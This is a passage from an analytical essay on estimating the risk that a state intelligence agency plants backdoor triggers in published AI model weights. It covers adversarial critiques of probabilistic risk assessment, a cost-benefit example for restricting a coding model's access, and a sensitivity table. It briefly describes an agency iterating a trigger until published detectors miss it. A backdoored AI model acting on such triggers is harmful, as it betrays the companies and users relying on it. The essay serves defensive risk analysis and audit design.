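Critics of this kind of calculation object that a spy agency, unlike a faulty pump, can change its behavior in response to what others believe about it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes this argument in detail. In one of its examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defenders have probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably would not work. The attacker therefore uses the ranking to choose the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. In a related reply, Brown and Cox say that an estimate the adversary uses in this way can be less accurate than a random guess.

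The same could happen with models. If buyers concluded that published weights were safe and stopped testing them, tampering would become more attractive. If they audited only the best-known developers, an agency might prefer an obscure developer whose models other companies build on.

Attackers can also learn things that defenders don't know. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A defender using a simple analysis would expect plan B and spend the whole budget defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will switch to A. In this example, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget between the two plans saves 576,000.

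For AI models, this objection applies most strongly to the detection probability. An agency could run published detectors on its own altered model before release and keep changing the trigger until none of them found it. Laboratory detection rates therefore probably overstate the chance of detecting tampering by a capable state, so an analyst should use a lower d than the studies report.

The objection is a smaller problem for the exporters' rate. That record already reflects the choices of agencies trying not to get caught, and an intelligence service's habits, budget and fear of embarrassment don't change every time a foreign buyer revises an estimate. But the record reflects how valuable tampering was when the main targets were phone networks. If AI agents make a trigger far more valuable, the old rate will be too low, and more years of router data won't show that.

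Brown and Cox recommend working with a set of possible probabilities and choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a software company would lose $20 million if someone used a backdoor in its coding model, and that for $50,000 a year it could restrict the model's access to files and networks, which would cut the loss by 80%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that any tampering leads to such an attack within the year. The restrictions pay for themselves if the annual probability of tampering is above about 0.3%. At 0.08%, the company would lose about $37,000 a year on average by buying them, and at 8.3% it would save nearly $1.3 million. A company that cannot tell where in that range the probability lies should probably buy them.

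### Guesses and false precision

The other common objection is that multiplying invented numbers produces an invented answer that looks precise. That is true of any single result, and nobody should cite "0.83%" as a finding. But the arithmetic can still show how much each guess matters. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" or "unacceptable" has also guessed about secrecy, motive and detection, but without stating those guesses, so other people cannot challenge them.

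Using the most pessimistic number does not solve the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later calculations, and that it is better to put all the available information into the prior and keep the full range of uncertainty. For a Chinese model, that information includes the agencies' power to compel firms, their easier alternatives, and the commercial cost of discovery.

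The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the estimate of 0.83% a year, which is based on no confirmed cases, 600 firm-years, a surfacing probability of 0.1 and a transfer factor of 1.

| Input | Illustrative range | Annual rate | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfacing probability | 0.5 to 0.01 | 0.17% to 8.3% | 50 |
| Transfer from hardware to models | 0.1 to 2 | 0.08% to 1.7% | 20 |
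| Firm-years | 3,000 to 300 | 0.17% to 1.7% | 10 |
| Number of cases | 0 to 2 | 0.83% to 4.2% | 5 |
| Number added to k by the prior | 0.5 to 1 | 0.83% to 1.7% | 2 |
| Effect of Article 7 on obedience | None to certain obedience | 0.83% to 1.4% | 1.7 |

The estimate depends most on the surfacing probability, the chance that an operation becomes public, at least with these ranges. A value of 0.5 would suit clumsy operations like GoldenSpy, while 0.01 would suit an operation that only a few people knew about. At 0.01, the 600 firm-years count as only six fully visible ones, and the 8.3% comes almost entirely from the prior. People who disagree about whether Chinese models are dangerous may therefore be disagreeing about how well the MSS keeps secrets, even if they argue about Article 7.

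Better evidence on secrecy would have to come from defectors, leaks or court cases, which no buyer can arrange. Detection is easier to study. A laboratory can plant triggers in copies of a Chinese model, give the copies to auditors who don't know which ones it altered, and count how many of the altered copies they identify. The result would give d for that model and that audit, at least against triggers as well hidden as the laboratory's.
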